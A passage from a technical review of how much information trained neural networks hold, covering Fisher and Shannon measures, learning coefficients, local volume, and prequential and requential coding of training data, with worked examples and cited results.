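This is the Fisher version, and its reference is a broad Gaussian that ignores the data. The Shannon version uses a different reference, the average of the noise distributions that the same training procedure would produce over all possible training sets. The expected divergence is then the mutual information between the weights and the data, and no other fixed reference gives a lower expected cost. But computing it requires knowing what training would do on every possible data set. If training is deterministic and adds no noise,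 mutual information can even be infinite, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*

Achille and colleagues built a toy problem small enough to calculate both the Shannon information and the Fisher version. A model with one weight had to learn the mean of 100 random numbers, and several values of the weight gave the same answer with different sensitivity. The Shannon information was about 4 nats, while the Fisher version, using the best Gaussian reference, gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats. Both fell when training used fewer examples per step, so the Fisher version could track changes even though its total was about a thousand times too high. For full-sized networks, they expect describing the weights to take far more information than describing the labels, and they are interested in how the information varies with β rather than its value at any one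 setting.

Random labels allow a more direct check, because the amount to memorize is easy to calculate. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, gave CIFAR-10 photographs random labels from the ten categories. Memorizing one label lowers the loss by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and should put 2.30 nats into the weights, so memorizing is worthwhile only when β is below 1. Networks of three quite different designs switched abruptly from fitting the random labels to ignoring them as β approached 1.

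They then set β to 0.1, trained on 30,000 photographs and randomized a growing share of the labels. Going from true labels to entirely random ones raised the measured information by about 3 nats (4.3 bits) per photograph, compared with the 3.3 bits in a ten-way label. The agreement is far better than in Dziugaite and Roy's coin-flip experiment, where the divergence was at least five times too large. But the 3 nats are a difference between networks. Each network's absolute figure contains an arbitrary constant, because the reference in this experiment was spread evenly over all orders of magnitude and its probabilities do not add up to a finite total.

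With true labels, by contrast, the network could fit the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. The amount of information it needed levelled off as the training set grew, as one would expect if it was learning a rule rather than memorizing the labels.

### The local learning coefficient

More data determines the weights more precisely. With n independent examples, a typical statistical model can determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, so describing it that precisely takes ½ log₂ n bits. For d parameters, the total grows as (d/2) log₂ n. If we treat the example model's 1.4 trillion tokens as independent examples, this comes to 1.41 trillion bits, more than the 16-bit file holds.

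The formula fails for neural networks because many different settings of the weights make the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. It uses the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y. If the excess loss is x² + y², the acceptable settings form a disc, and making the tolerance 16 times stricter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 16. Specifying a point in the disc then takes 4 more bits, and λ is 1, half the number of weights. If the excess loss is x² and y has no effect, the acceptable settings form a strip, which becomes 4 times narrower. That takes 2 more bits, so λ is 1/2. If the excess loss is x⁴, the strip's width halves, which takes 1 more bit, so λ is 1/4.

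Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a suitable code describes the model and the data in about λ log₂ n bits more than an ideal code would need for the data alone. The learning coefficient λ thus replaces d/2. Their proof assumes that the examples are independent, which they consider a severe weakness for text, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution.

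The local learning coefficient is the same exponent measured around one trained network. To estimate it, researchers run noisy training steps that stay close to the trained weights and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate is higher when moving the weights raises the loss in more directions.

Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with how far Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion weights could be compressed at many points during training. At each point, they found the smallest number of levels the weights could be rounded to without raising the loss by more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The relation was looser when they compressed the models by factorizing their weight matrices.

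The straight line is weaker support for the theory than it looks. According to the paper's derivation, the coefficient should be proportional to the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the paper plots it against the number of levels itself. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, but the fit does not test the predicted form. Both plotted quantities also rise during training, and a plot of the number of levels against training steps looks much the same.

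The absolute values are a bigger problem because the estimated coefficients are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues list this among the serious problems of current practice. A coefficient of 500 and a trillion examples would imply that about 20,000 bits can describe an entire language model. The estimates also change with the settings of the noisy training, and the one setting that theory recommends is too unstable to use. They may rank snapshots of one model correctly, but they cannot yet give the total number of bits in its weights.

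### Hitting the network at random

The most literal measure of selected information is how often chance would produce the same result. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that a network's random starting weights would fall in a certain region around its trained weights. Within this region, the network's predictions stay within 0.01 nats of KL divergence of the trained network's. They call this probability the local volume.

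For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the probability that weights drawn from the starting distribution behave like the trained network came to about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. Its negative base-2 logarithm is 1.2 billion bits. This is exactly the selected information when the starting distribution is the reference and the outcome is a network that behaves like the trained one. It is also the KL divergence between the starting distribution restricted to such networks and the full starting distribution, so it measures how far training narrowed the possibilities.

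The region is too small to hit by random sampling, so Scherlis and Belrose measure its size from inside. They pick a random direction from the trained weights, find the distance at which the predictions have drifted by 0.01 nats, and repeat. In 31 million dimensions, volume depends on the 31-millionth power of distance, so a few unusually long directions can contain nearly all of it. Ordinary sampling misses these directions, so the method favours ones that appear flat from statistics the training algorithm already keeps. This raises the volume estimate considerably, but they do not know how close it is to the true volume. Since large overestimates of the volume are very unlikely, 1.2 billion bits is probably too high.

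This number is strange because it works out to about 39 bits per weight, while a file that stores every weight at 32 bits takes up only 0.99 billion bits. The Gaussian reference may explain part of the excess. A weight that ends up seven standard deviations from the centre adds about 35 bits for its position alone, however much noise it tolerates, whereas the file uses 32 bits for every weight, whatever its size.

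The selected information also depends on which networks count as the same outcome. The region contains only networks that make nearly the same predictions as this one and are connected to it by a straight line of similar networks. Reordering a layer's hidden units gives equivalent networks elsewhere, but including them would change the count by only 8,500 bits for a layer of 1,000 units. If the target were any network with an equally low loss, many networks that make different mistakes would also qualify, and the selected information would be lower. As with the label that set two weights alike, part of the improbability may come from the training procedure rather than the data.

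The comparisons between networks are easier to trust. The local volume of the Pythia model shrank throughout training, rapidly at first and then steadily. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, and pushed one to do badly on held-out pictures while still fitting its training data. By the end, this network had the smaller volume, so it took more bits to specify even though it was worse at classifying new pictures.

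### The reparameterization objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, objected that flatness depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights represents the network. Many networks use units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of such units by 100, and dividing all the weights coming out by 100, leaves every prediction the same. But the outgoing weights now tolerate only a hundredth as much noise, and the curvature along them is 10,000 times greater. A flat minimum can therefore be made sharp without changing how well the network generalizes.

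The rescaling also changes the volume, unless the numbers of incoming and outgoing weights are equal. With 1,000 more incoming weights than outgoing ones, it multiplies the volume by 100 to the power of 1,000, which removes 6,644 bits from a count based on volume alone.

Achille and Soatto reply that they claim only that flat minima have low information, not that minima with low information must be flat, so a sharp minimum that generalizes is no counterexample. Their noise is also proportional to the size of each weight, so rescaling a weight rescales its noise. Because their reference distribution is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the information in the weight stays the same, but their totals include an arbitrary constant.

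Achille and colleagues add that flatness should be considered together with stability, meaning how far the final weights move when the training data change slightly. Their approximation to the Shannon information measures this movement in units of the tolerated noise. Stretching a coordinate scales both the movement and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The learning coefficient doesn't change either, because stretching multiplies the volume by the same factor at every tolerance, which leaves the exponent the same.

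The objection therefore rules out raw flatness as a measure of information, but not KL divergence, which keeps its value if one rewrites the reference distribution in the new coordinates along with the network. If the reference stays fixed, the two versions of the network get different code lengths. Both are valid, and a sender can use the shorter one.

### What the noise width and the reference do to the total

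With 70 billion weights, modest changes to the assumed width of the reference distribution or the tolerated noise can change the total by tens of billions of bits. If the reference is on average ten times as wide as the noise, the example model holds 233 billion bits. A ratio of 16 gives 280 billion, the same as 4-bit quantization, and a ratio of 100 gives 465 billion. Doubling the width of a reference that already matches the spread of the weights adds 32 billion bits. Halving it adds 81 billion, because too many weights then lie in its tails.

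The noise width depends on how much damage is acceptable. Where the loss is quadratic, allowing four times the damage doubles the noise and removes one bit per weight, or 70 billion bits in a model with 70 billion weights. Scherlis and Belrose saw this kind of scaling in the 31-million-weight Pythia model. At that rate, tightening their cutoff from 0.01 to 0.0001 nats would add about 100 million bits.

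Scherlis and Belrose's result is hard to reconcile with the learning coefficients. It corresponds to an exponent of about 15 million, half the number of weights, whereas Urdshals and colleagues estimate hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference arises because they measure changes in the predictions instead of the loss, or because their Gaussian reference limits how far flat directions can extend.

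## Coding the data in the order the model learns it

The rerun argument describes a network indirectly, by the data and the recipe that produced it. A model can compress that data while it is still training, which shortens a description that looked far too long to be useful for a trillion tokens. The length of the compressed data depends on how fast the loss falls, and not directly on the number of weights or their precision.

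### Sending the model first

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 60,000 MNIST training pictures, but only the sender has the labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, which makes 199,000 bits in all. A two-part code sends a trained network first, and then the labels, coded with the network's predictions. Its length is

$$L(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)},$$

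where L(θ) is the number of bits that describe the weights and the sum is the network's remaining surprise at the labels. A better network shortens the second part, but it is only worth sending if it saves more bits than it costs.

Judged by two-part codes, the networks that predict best do not compress their data at all. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier whose weights take 428 million bits at 32 bits each, while the 50,000 labels take only 166,000 bits without any model. Standard compression tools shrank a similar network to 14 million bits, which is still more than 80 times the size of the labels.

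### Training two copies in step

A prequential code, which goes back to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984, never sends the weights. It works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver agree on a network design, a random seed and a training procedure, so they start with identical networks.
2. The sender codes the first label with the untrained network's predictions. The receiver has the same predictions and can decode it.
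3. Both train their copies on that label in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
4. The sender codes the second label with the updated network, both train again, and so on to the end.

The receiver finishes with all the labels and the trained network.

A simple example is a model that predicts flips of a biased coin, giving heads a probability of (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), based on the flips so far. The first flip takes 1 bit to code. If it lands heads, the predicted probability of heads rises to 2/3, so a second heads takes 0.58 bits, and a third takes 0.42. Ten flips with nine heads take log₂ 110 = 6.8 bits in total, whatever their order. The final model, which gives heads a probability of 10/12, would have coded the same flips in 5.0 bits, so not knowing the coin's bias in advance added 1.8 bits. For 1,000 flips with 900 heads, the total is 474.4 bits and the final model would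 need 469.0, a difference of 5.4. Nearly all of the total comes from the randomness of the flips. The difference grows only about as fast as ½ log₂ n, where n is the number of flips, which is the usual number of bits needed for one parameter.

For a language model, each token costs the loss that the model has on it just before training on it. If we plot this loss against the number of tokens seen, the total code length is the area under the curve. Coding the same text with the final model would cost a rectangle as high as the final loss. What remains after subtracting the rectangle is the area between the curve and its final level, called the regret:

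$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\theta_{i-1}}(x_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{p_{\theta_n}(x_i)}\right].$$

Blier and Ollivier interpret this difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out that, under this interpretation, a simple model is one that training finds from few examples.

### The labels of MNIST in 4,100 bits

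Blier and Ollivier retrained the network only at chosen points and used each version to code the next block of labels. They compared this code with a variational code, which sends noisy weights by the bits-back method of Hinton and van Camp.

| Code | MNIST labels (kilobits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 labels (kilobits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
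| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Coding the MNIST labels with an eight-layer network took 4.10 kilobits, or 0.07 bits per label. The receiver ends up with the network too, so 4.10 kilobits is an upper limit on the information in the network's weights for anyone who already has the pictures. Lotfi and colleagues needed a similar amount, 3,000 bits, for the weights of a different digit classifier, which they compressed by an unrelated method.

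The variational codes compressed the data poorly even though training minimized their length directly. On CIFAR-10, the shortest one came from a small network that misclassified a third of the test images. Classical theory doesn't predict such a gap between codes. For a simple statistical model with d parameters and n data points, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all need about (d/2) log₂ n bits beyond the randomness of the data. Blier and Ollivier tried several reference distributions for the weights and got similar results, so they suspect other causes. The optimization may have been imperfect, or independent Gaussian noise may be too crude a description of the weights that work. The exact Bayesian code, which nobody can compute for such networks, might also be long. Whatever the cause, a variational code can overstate the information in a classifier several times over.

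A prequential code also wastes bits early on, because a large network that has seen only a few examples tends to make confident wrong guesses, and the correct labels then take many bits to encode. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 pictures, but its total code length didn't fall below that of uniform guessing until 5,000. Switching between several models during the early stages reduces this waste. Without switching, the extra bits count toward the regret, although they reflect bad guesses rather than anything the final weights contain.

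### Separating patterns from memorized noise

Regret also grows when a network memorizes labels. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment with 55,000 coin-flip labels, any code takes at least 55,000 bits on average to send the labels. A network that has memorized them all can code them in almost no bits, so the regret is at least 55,000 bits. That may be a fair count of what the weights store, but none of the stored information helps the network label new pictures.

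Zhang and colleagues therefore measured information transfer by how much training shortens the prequential code for fresh examples. With one fresh example, the expected saving is the reduction in test loss. The saving increases with more examples, but it can't exceed the regret measured against the best model of that design. They used 5,000 or 10,000 examples, and the absolute number of bits depends on that choice.

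To check their measure, the researchers generated text from random tables of word pairs, so they knew how much information there was to learn. The measured transfer rose almost in proportion to the true amount, with a correlation of about 0.98. They also split CIFAR-10 into three tasks: telling vehicles apart, telling animals apart, and telling vehicles from animals. Networks that learned the tasks one after another gained about the same total information as networks trained on everything at once. About a quarter of the information for telling animals apart was also useful for telling vehicles apart. The transfer rose roughly with the logarithm of the training set's size, then levelled off.

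### A growth law for language models

Finzi and colleagues used prequential coding as a second way to limit the information in compute-optimal language models. The loss of such a model roughly follows the scaling law, so the area above the final loss has a formula. After k tokens, the predicted loss is

$$E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{k^{\beta}}.$$

The first two terms are the same throughout training and cancel in the subtraction. What remains, for D tokens, is

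$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(\frac{B}{k^{\beta}}-\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)\approx\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,D^{1-\beta}\ \text{nats}.$$

The regret therefore grows more slowly than the amount of text. With β at about 0.37, doubling the text increases the regret by about 55 percent, so the bits per token fall. The paper's asymptotic formula omits the coefficient B, which greatly affects the total but not the rate of growth.

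They also measured the area directly from the loss curves of the Pythia models, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted it with 600,000 × N^0.5 bits, where the exponent is uncertain by 0.1. Storage at 4 bits per weight grows in proportion to N, so they estimate that it would exceed the regret above about 20 billion parameters.

All the Pythia models are smaller than that. For a model with a billion parameters, the fit gives 19 billion bits, while 4-bit storage takes 4 billion and even the uncompressed 16-bit file takes 16 billion. Prequential coding therefore gives a smaller total than quantization only when the fit is extrapolated to larger models, although the slower growth appears within the measured range.

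### The total for the example model

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are a poor basis for the example model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published plot, and found that the formula did not fit them. The published exponents were too heavily rounded, and the fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. With its constants slightly rounded, the corrected fit is

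$$L(N,D)\approx 1.82+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

For 1.4 trillion tokens, the regret is then

$$0.577\times 2085\times(1.4\times 10^{12})^{0.634}\approx 6.1\times 10^{10}\ \text{nats},$$

or about 88 billion bits. That is 11 gigabytes, 1.25 bits per parameter and 0.06 bits per token. Without the coefficient B, the total would have been only 42 million bits.

The original constants give 128 billion bits with the published rounding and 114 billion without it. The Pythia fit, extended to 70 billion parameters, gives 159 billion. This figure is probably higher partly because the scaling law describes the end of a training run, and a model partway through a long run usually has a higher loss than one finishing a shorter run at the same point. The standard error of B is more than half of B, but errors in B and β largely offset each other within the range of the data, so the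 total is less uncertain than the error in B alone would make it. The formula also predicts impossibly high losses for the first few million tokens, including over 2,000 nats on the first, but these tokens contribute less than a thousandth of the total.

A more serious problem is that the formula no longer includes the number of parameters. It would also give a regret of 88 billion bits for a model with one billion parameters trained on the same text, more than five times the size of that model's file at 16 bits per parameter. The weights cannot hold that much, so the regret must include bits that are not in them when training ends. Some may have entered the weights and been overwritten later.

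Other bits in the regret were probably never stored as separate information. Qiu and colleagues explain that, at every step, a prequential code includes bits for everything the model has yet to learn, although one step of training can teach it only a little of that. If knowing a fact would shorten the code by 1 bit each time the fact comes up, and the model must see it a hundred times before learning it, the regret includes about 100 bits for that one fact.

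### Why the difference is not a code for the model

The full prequential code is valid because a receiver can decode it, but subtracting two lengths does not produce a decodable message that describes the weights. The argument for using the difference is that, up to small terms, the Kolmogorov complexity of a model equals that of the model and data together minus that of the data given the model.

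In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues find two gaps in this argument. First, both measured code lengths are only upper limits, so subtracting one from the other gives neither an upper nor a lower limit. Suppose training copied each of a thousand coin flips into a weight that has no effect on the predictions. The loss would stay at 1 bit per flip and the regret would be zero, but the weights would contain a thousand random bits. Second, even if the difference were right, it would only show that a short program for the model exists, and that program might take far too long to run.

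They still recommend the difference as a crude estimate because it needs only the loss curve of an existing run. In their experiments, it was typically several times larger than the length of a requential code, which a receiver can decode into a model, but the two ranked data sets in much the same way.

Yang and colleagues take another route to a guarantee, through averages over many possible training runs. Their setting is again labelled pictures. Keep the pictures fixed, draw their labels from the true odds, train a network and repeat. The weights that result from all these runs form the reference distribution. Under a condition on how well the network fits, they prove that

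$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ \ge\ I(\text{labels};\text{weights}\mid\text{pictures})+\mathbb{E}\big[D(P\,\|\,Q)\big],$$

where P is the true distribution of the labels and Q is the one implied by the successive predictions. The last term is never negative, so the expected regret is at least the mutual information between the labels and the final weights. If training is deterministic, that equals the average length of the best code for the weights under this reference. If training involves random choices, the bits-back argument removes their cost.

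This reference already includes the true relation between pictures and labels. If each picture could have only one label, every run of a deterministic procedure would produce the same weights, so their description length would be zero however much the network had learned. Similarly, if the climate was certain to turn cold, we learn nothing about it from which animals survive a cull. The theorem therefore limits how much the weights depend on chance in the labels, which can be much less than the information needed by a receiver who did not know the task.

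The condition is that the trained network gives the actual labels at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would. This observer knows the final weights, the training procedure and the true odds. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the network fits its labels almost perfectly and many sets of labels lead to the same weights. It fails if the network fits poorly or has memorized so much that the weights identify the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a real network.

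Language models trained in a single pass probably violate this condition. Averaged over runs, it requires a training loss no higher than the true entropy of the data. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, the example model's loss is about 1.97 nats per token, which is above the text's entropy of about 1.82. In that case, the theorem does not support the figure of 88 billion bits. Yang and colleagues did not test language models, and they name large-scale pretraining as a case that strains their assumptions.

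The researchers trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, varying the depth and the training settings. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance on CIFAR-10, and above 0.9 on CIFAR-100. A direct estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss on CIFAR-10. Three CIFAR-100 networks that had fitted their training data poorly had negative regret, which cannot limit any description length.

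These correlations show that regret is a useful warning of overfitting, but they do not test whether it gives the right number of bits. The gap in loss is the loss on unseen pictures minus the final training loss. Regret is the sum of the losses on pictures the network has not yet trained on, minus the same training loss. The two would therefore tend to rise together even if regret were unrelated to description length.

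### Excess description length and fine-tuning

Companies usually adapt a language model by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. If its performance improves, the examples may have taught it something new or merely brought out an ability it already had. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to distinguish these cases by the number of bits involved. Their measure is the prequential code length minus what n new examples would cost under the final model:

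$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta_n),$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and L_test is the average loss on held-out examples. The only change from regret is that test loss replaces training loss, so memorizing coin-flip labels no longer counts. Donoway and colleagues show that the expected value is zero for random labels if the model's predictions stay near even odds. They also prove that it is never negative on average if no training step raises the expected test loss. It can be negative if training continues so long that the model gets worse on new examples.

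The scaling law predicts test loss, so 88 billion bits is also the excess description length of the example model. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss any model of the same design could reach. For the example model, that would be its predicted loss with unlimited text, which would raise the total to about 239 billion bits. The extra bits represent patterns the model had not learned when training stopped.

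For fine-tuning, the count starts from the pretrained model. Donoway and colleagues use toy problems to show what to expect, including one in which a single label can identify which of many rules applies. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" label takes 10 bits to encode and rules out all the others. But "yes" is rare, and the average label for this input carries only about 0.01 bits. A well-chosen example can therefore accomplish far more than a typical one, provided the model already contains the rule.

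In teaching, by contrast, the information absorbed per example should rise as the examples come to cover every concept, then fall because later examples mostly repeat what the model knows. If a task involves 100 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to see them all. Until then, the test loss stays high on the missing concepts. Rare concepts contribute little, since a rule that saves 1 bit on 1 percent of inputs adds only 0.01 bits per example to the expected improvement.

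Learning the format of the answers can obscure this pattern. A model may first learn from a few examples to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", absorbing an early burst of bits unrelated to arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

Experiments suggest that bringing out an existing ability can take very little information. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance, and that eliciting an ability and teaching a new one leave distinct patterns in the excess description length. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 3,200 bits. The ability itself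 may involve far more information, which pretraining had already written into the other weights.

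## Coding only what a teacher adds to the student

A prequential code reproduces every training token exactly. Subtracting the bits used for that detail leaves a number that isn't the length of any message a receiver could decode. Qiu and colleagues avoid the subtraction with a method they call requential coding. A student model trains on text it generates itself. A second model, the teacher, usually trains on real data. Its predictions determine which of the student's samples the student learns from, and the code records only those choices.

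### A round with two coins

Suppose the data are coin flips. The student currently gives heads a probability of 80 percent, and the teacher has learned from real flips to give it 90 percent. The sender has both models, the receiver has only the student, and both have the same random seed. One round works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver use the seed to draw the same numbered list of flips from the student. Suppose the list begins with tails, heads, heads.
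2. The sender compares the two models. The teacher gives heads 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times the student's probability, and tails 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 times. The sender accepts every heads and, at random, 0.5/1.125 = 4/9 of the tails.
3. Suppose the sender rejects the first flip and accepts the second. The message is then the number 2.
4. The receiver looks up flip 2, which is heads. Both train their copies of the student on it in exactly the same way, and the next round begins.

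Out of 900 flips from the student, about 720 are heads and 180 are tails. The sender accepts all 720 heads and 80 of the tails, so 90 percent of the accepted flips are heads. This matches flips from the teacher, although the receiver never needs the teacher.

A separate message for every flip would waste bits, because even the shortest message takes one binary digit. The sender therefore handles a whole batch at a time, so that each entry in the list is, say, a batch of 1,000 flips. Coding one particular batch of the teacher's flips with the student's predictions would take 522 bits on average. The KL divergence of the teacher from the student is only 0.053 bits per flip, or 53 bits for the batch. With a more efficient rule for choosing the entry, Qiu and colleagues prove that its number takes on average at most

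$$D+2\log_2(1+D)+5.21\ \text{bits},$$

where D is the divergence for the batch. That is 70 bits here, far below even the 469 bits of entropy in the teacher's batch. The code can be this short because the receiver doesn't need any particular batch. Any typical batch from the teacher will do, and the shared seed supplies most of its randomness.

In the experiments, a batch has over 100,000 tokens and the extra terms hardly matter. If Pₜ and Qₜ are the distributions of the student and the teacher over batches at step t, the code for the final student takes about

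$$L\approx\sum_t D(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)\ \text{bits}.$$

This sum has no term for the entropy of the data. If the real data are fair coin flips, both models predict nearly even odds, and each batch takes only a few bits, however many flips it contains. The sum also has no term for the number of parameters, because the starting weights come from the seed and the receiver can repeat every later change to them. Doubling the number of weights would not change the code length if the predictions stayed the same. In practice, a model's size affects how it learns, so the code length can go up or down.

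### Choosing a teacher and searching the list

A teacher that had mastered the data in advance would make the code long, because every step would include the full difference between the student and the finished model. Finzi and colleagues show that regret approximates the code length with such a teacher. The code is much shorter if the teacher stays only slightly ahead of the student. Qiu and colleagues start the teacher from the same weights as the student, so the first divergence is zero, and train it on real data with the same settings.

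They also found two ways to shorten the code further. The first is to average the teacher's recent weights, which removes random fluctuations that the student would otherwise have to follow. The second is to periodically pause the student, replace the teacher with a copy of it, and train this copy on real data until its loss matches the old teacher's. The new teacher predicts as well as the old one but usually differs less from the student. This retraining uses extra real data but adds no bits to the code, because the receiver never has to repeat it.

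Sending a model this way can be infeasible because the search takes too long. For the 1,000 coin flips, a good approximate method would have to search about 2⁵³ batches, or 9 quadrillion, and a simple accept-or-reject rule would need about 2¹⁷⁰. According to *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025), the search time for exact methods generally depends on the largest ratio between the two probabilities rather than on the average that defines KL divergence. A language model with 100 million parameters and a code of 1 bit per parameter would need about 26,000 bits per training step, which means searching about 2²⁶⁰⁰⁰ batches.

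Smaller blocks make the search practical but lengthen the code. If each block had 10 bits of divergence, the sender would search about a thousand candidates per block. By Qiu and colleagues' formulas, encoding would take roughly 700 times the computation of ordinary training, and the limit on the code length would more than double.

Measuring the length of the code is much easier. Training the student on samples drawn directly from the teacher is statistically equivalent, and adding up the divergences then gives the expected length. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. The results below come from this shortcut. It shows that a code of that length exists, which is enough for a generalization bound. For a run with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues estimate that the actual message's length would differ from the expected length by less than 1 percent.

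The code describes only the student, so compressing a model already trained in the usual way requires training a student that approximates it. Quantization also changes the model, but it works directly on the finished weights, without a second training run.

### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens from each of three sources: web text with a token for each character, web text with the usual word pieces, and small grey pictures with a token for each pixel. The requential code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than the prequential code. The prequential code took more than the 3.2 billion bits needed to store the parameters at 32 bits each, so it did not compress the model. The requential code took less than 400 million bits, or 4 bits per parameter, and much less for the characters and the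 pictures. Regret was also well above the length of the requential code.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the code took roughly 1 bit per parameter. Except among the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power law in model size, up to a billion parameters.

The researchers also compared models at equal loss by counting the bits each had needed by the time it reached the smallest model's final loss. This total also fell as the parameter count grew a hundredfold. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss in fewer steps and with fewer choices to record.

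Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, gave a similar result. The researchers trained up to eight networks of 77 million parameters each on the same accepted text, so one message was enough to rebuild them all. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to match the final loss of a single network, even though writing out the weights of eight networks would take eight times as many bits as writing out the weights of one.

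Each figure is only an upper limit, and decoding the larger model takes more computation, so a large network has not necessarily learned something simpler than a small one with the same loss. Qiu and colleagues think a larger model could help to compress a smaller one further. But the results do refute the assumption that a network with more weights must contain more information.

The shorter codes also tighten the PAC-Bayes bound on a model's loss on new data. Qiu and colleagues compared their bound with one for a hypothetical quantizer that stores each weight in 4 bits without harming the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, their bound was tighter and improved with model size. On 2 billion characters of text, it fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. If the bits per parameter keep falling as a power law, the maximum gap the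 bound allows between training loss and loss on new text will approach zero as models grow.

They then trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens. The bound was best after about one pass. After that, the penalty for the length of the code rose faster than the training loss fell, which they interpret as the model gradually memorizing details. But the penalty had to rise, because the code can only get longer and repeated text adds no new examples, so only the speed of the rise is evidence of memorization.

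### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

A data set can contain a great deal of information but very little that a model could learn. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi and colleagues separate the two for an observer with a limited amount of computation. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples like it, within T steps. The best one minimizes

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

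where |P| is the length of the program in bits. They call the length of this best program the epiplexity of the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits the observer still needs to specify the data with the program's help.

A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because the best model of them is a tiny program that gives even odds on each flip. Their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. For a long string of alternating zeros and ones, both quantities are close to zero. The output of a secure random number generator, like real coin flips, has high time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity, although its Shannon entropy is no larger than the seed's length in bits.

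Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks of many sizes, measure each one with the requential code or with regret, and keep the one with the smallest total code length for the available computation. A better program might divide the total differently, so an estimate of epiplexity can be too high or too low. Theory does not yet explain the large values they measure. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, but their estimates for natural data grow much faster.

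One comparison used 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small pictures, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then pictures, although the pictures had the most total information. More than 99 percent of the information in the pictures was random detail, such as the exact brightness of single pixels.

They used published scaling laws and regret to estimate the information in a trillion tokens, given a budget of 10²⁵ operations, about the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their formula and constants give about 80 billion bits of epiplexity for language and 2.7 trillion bits of time-bounded entropy, so about 3 percent of the information is structure. The best program for that budget would be a network with about 1.4 trillion parameters, trained on 840 billion tokens.

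The same calculation gives roughly 4.5 billion bits for 32-by-32-pixel images with one token per pixel, and about 12 billion for images whose tokens stand for learned visual patterns. The ranking therefore depends partly on how the data are presented to the model. The figure for language is also rough, because it relies on regret and on the scaling-law constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

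The order of the data can change its epiplexity, the amount of structure a model learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but raised their epiplexity, since the model had to infer how the position could have arisen. After fine-tuning, the models trained with the position first were better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and did about as well on chess puzzles. Higher epiplexity does not guarantee such gains, because the structure a model learns may not be useful for a given task.

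### Where AlphaZero's knowledge comes from

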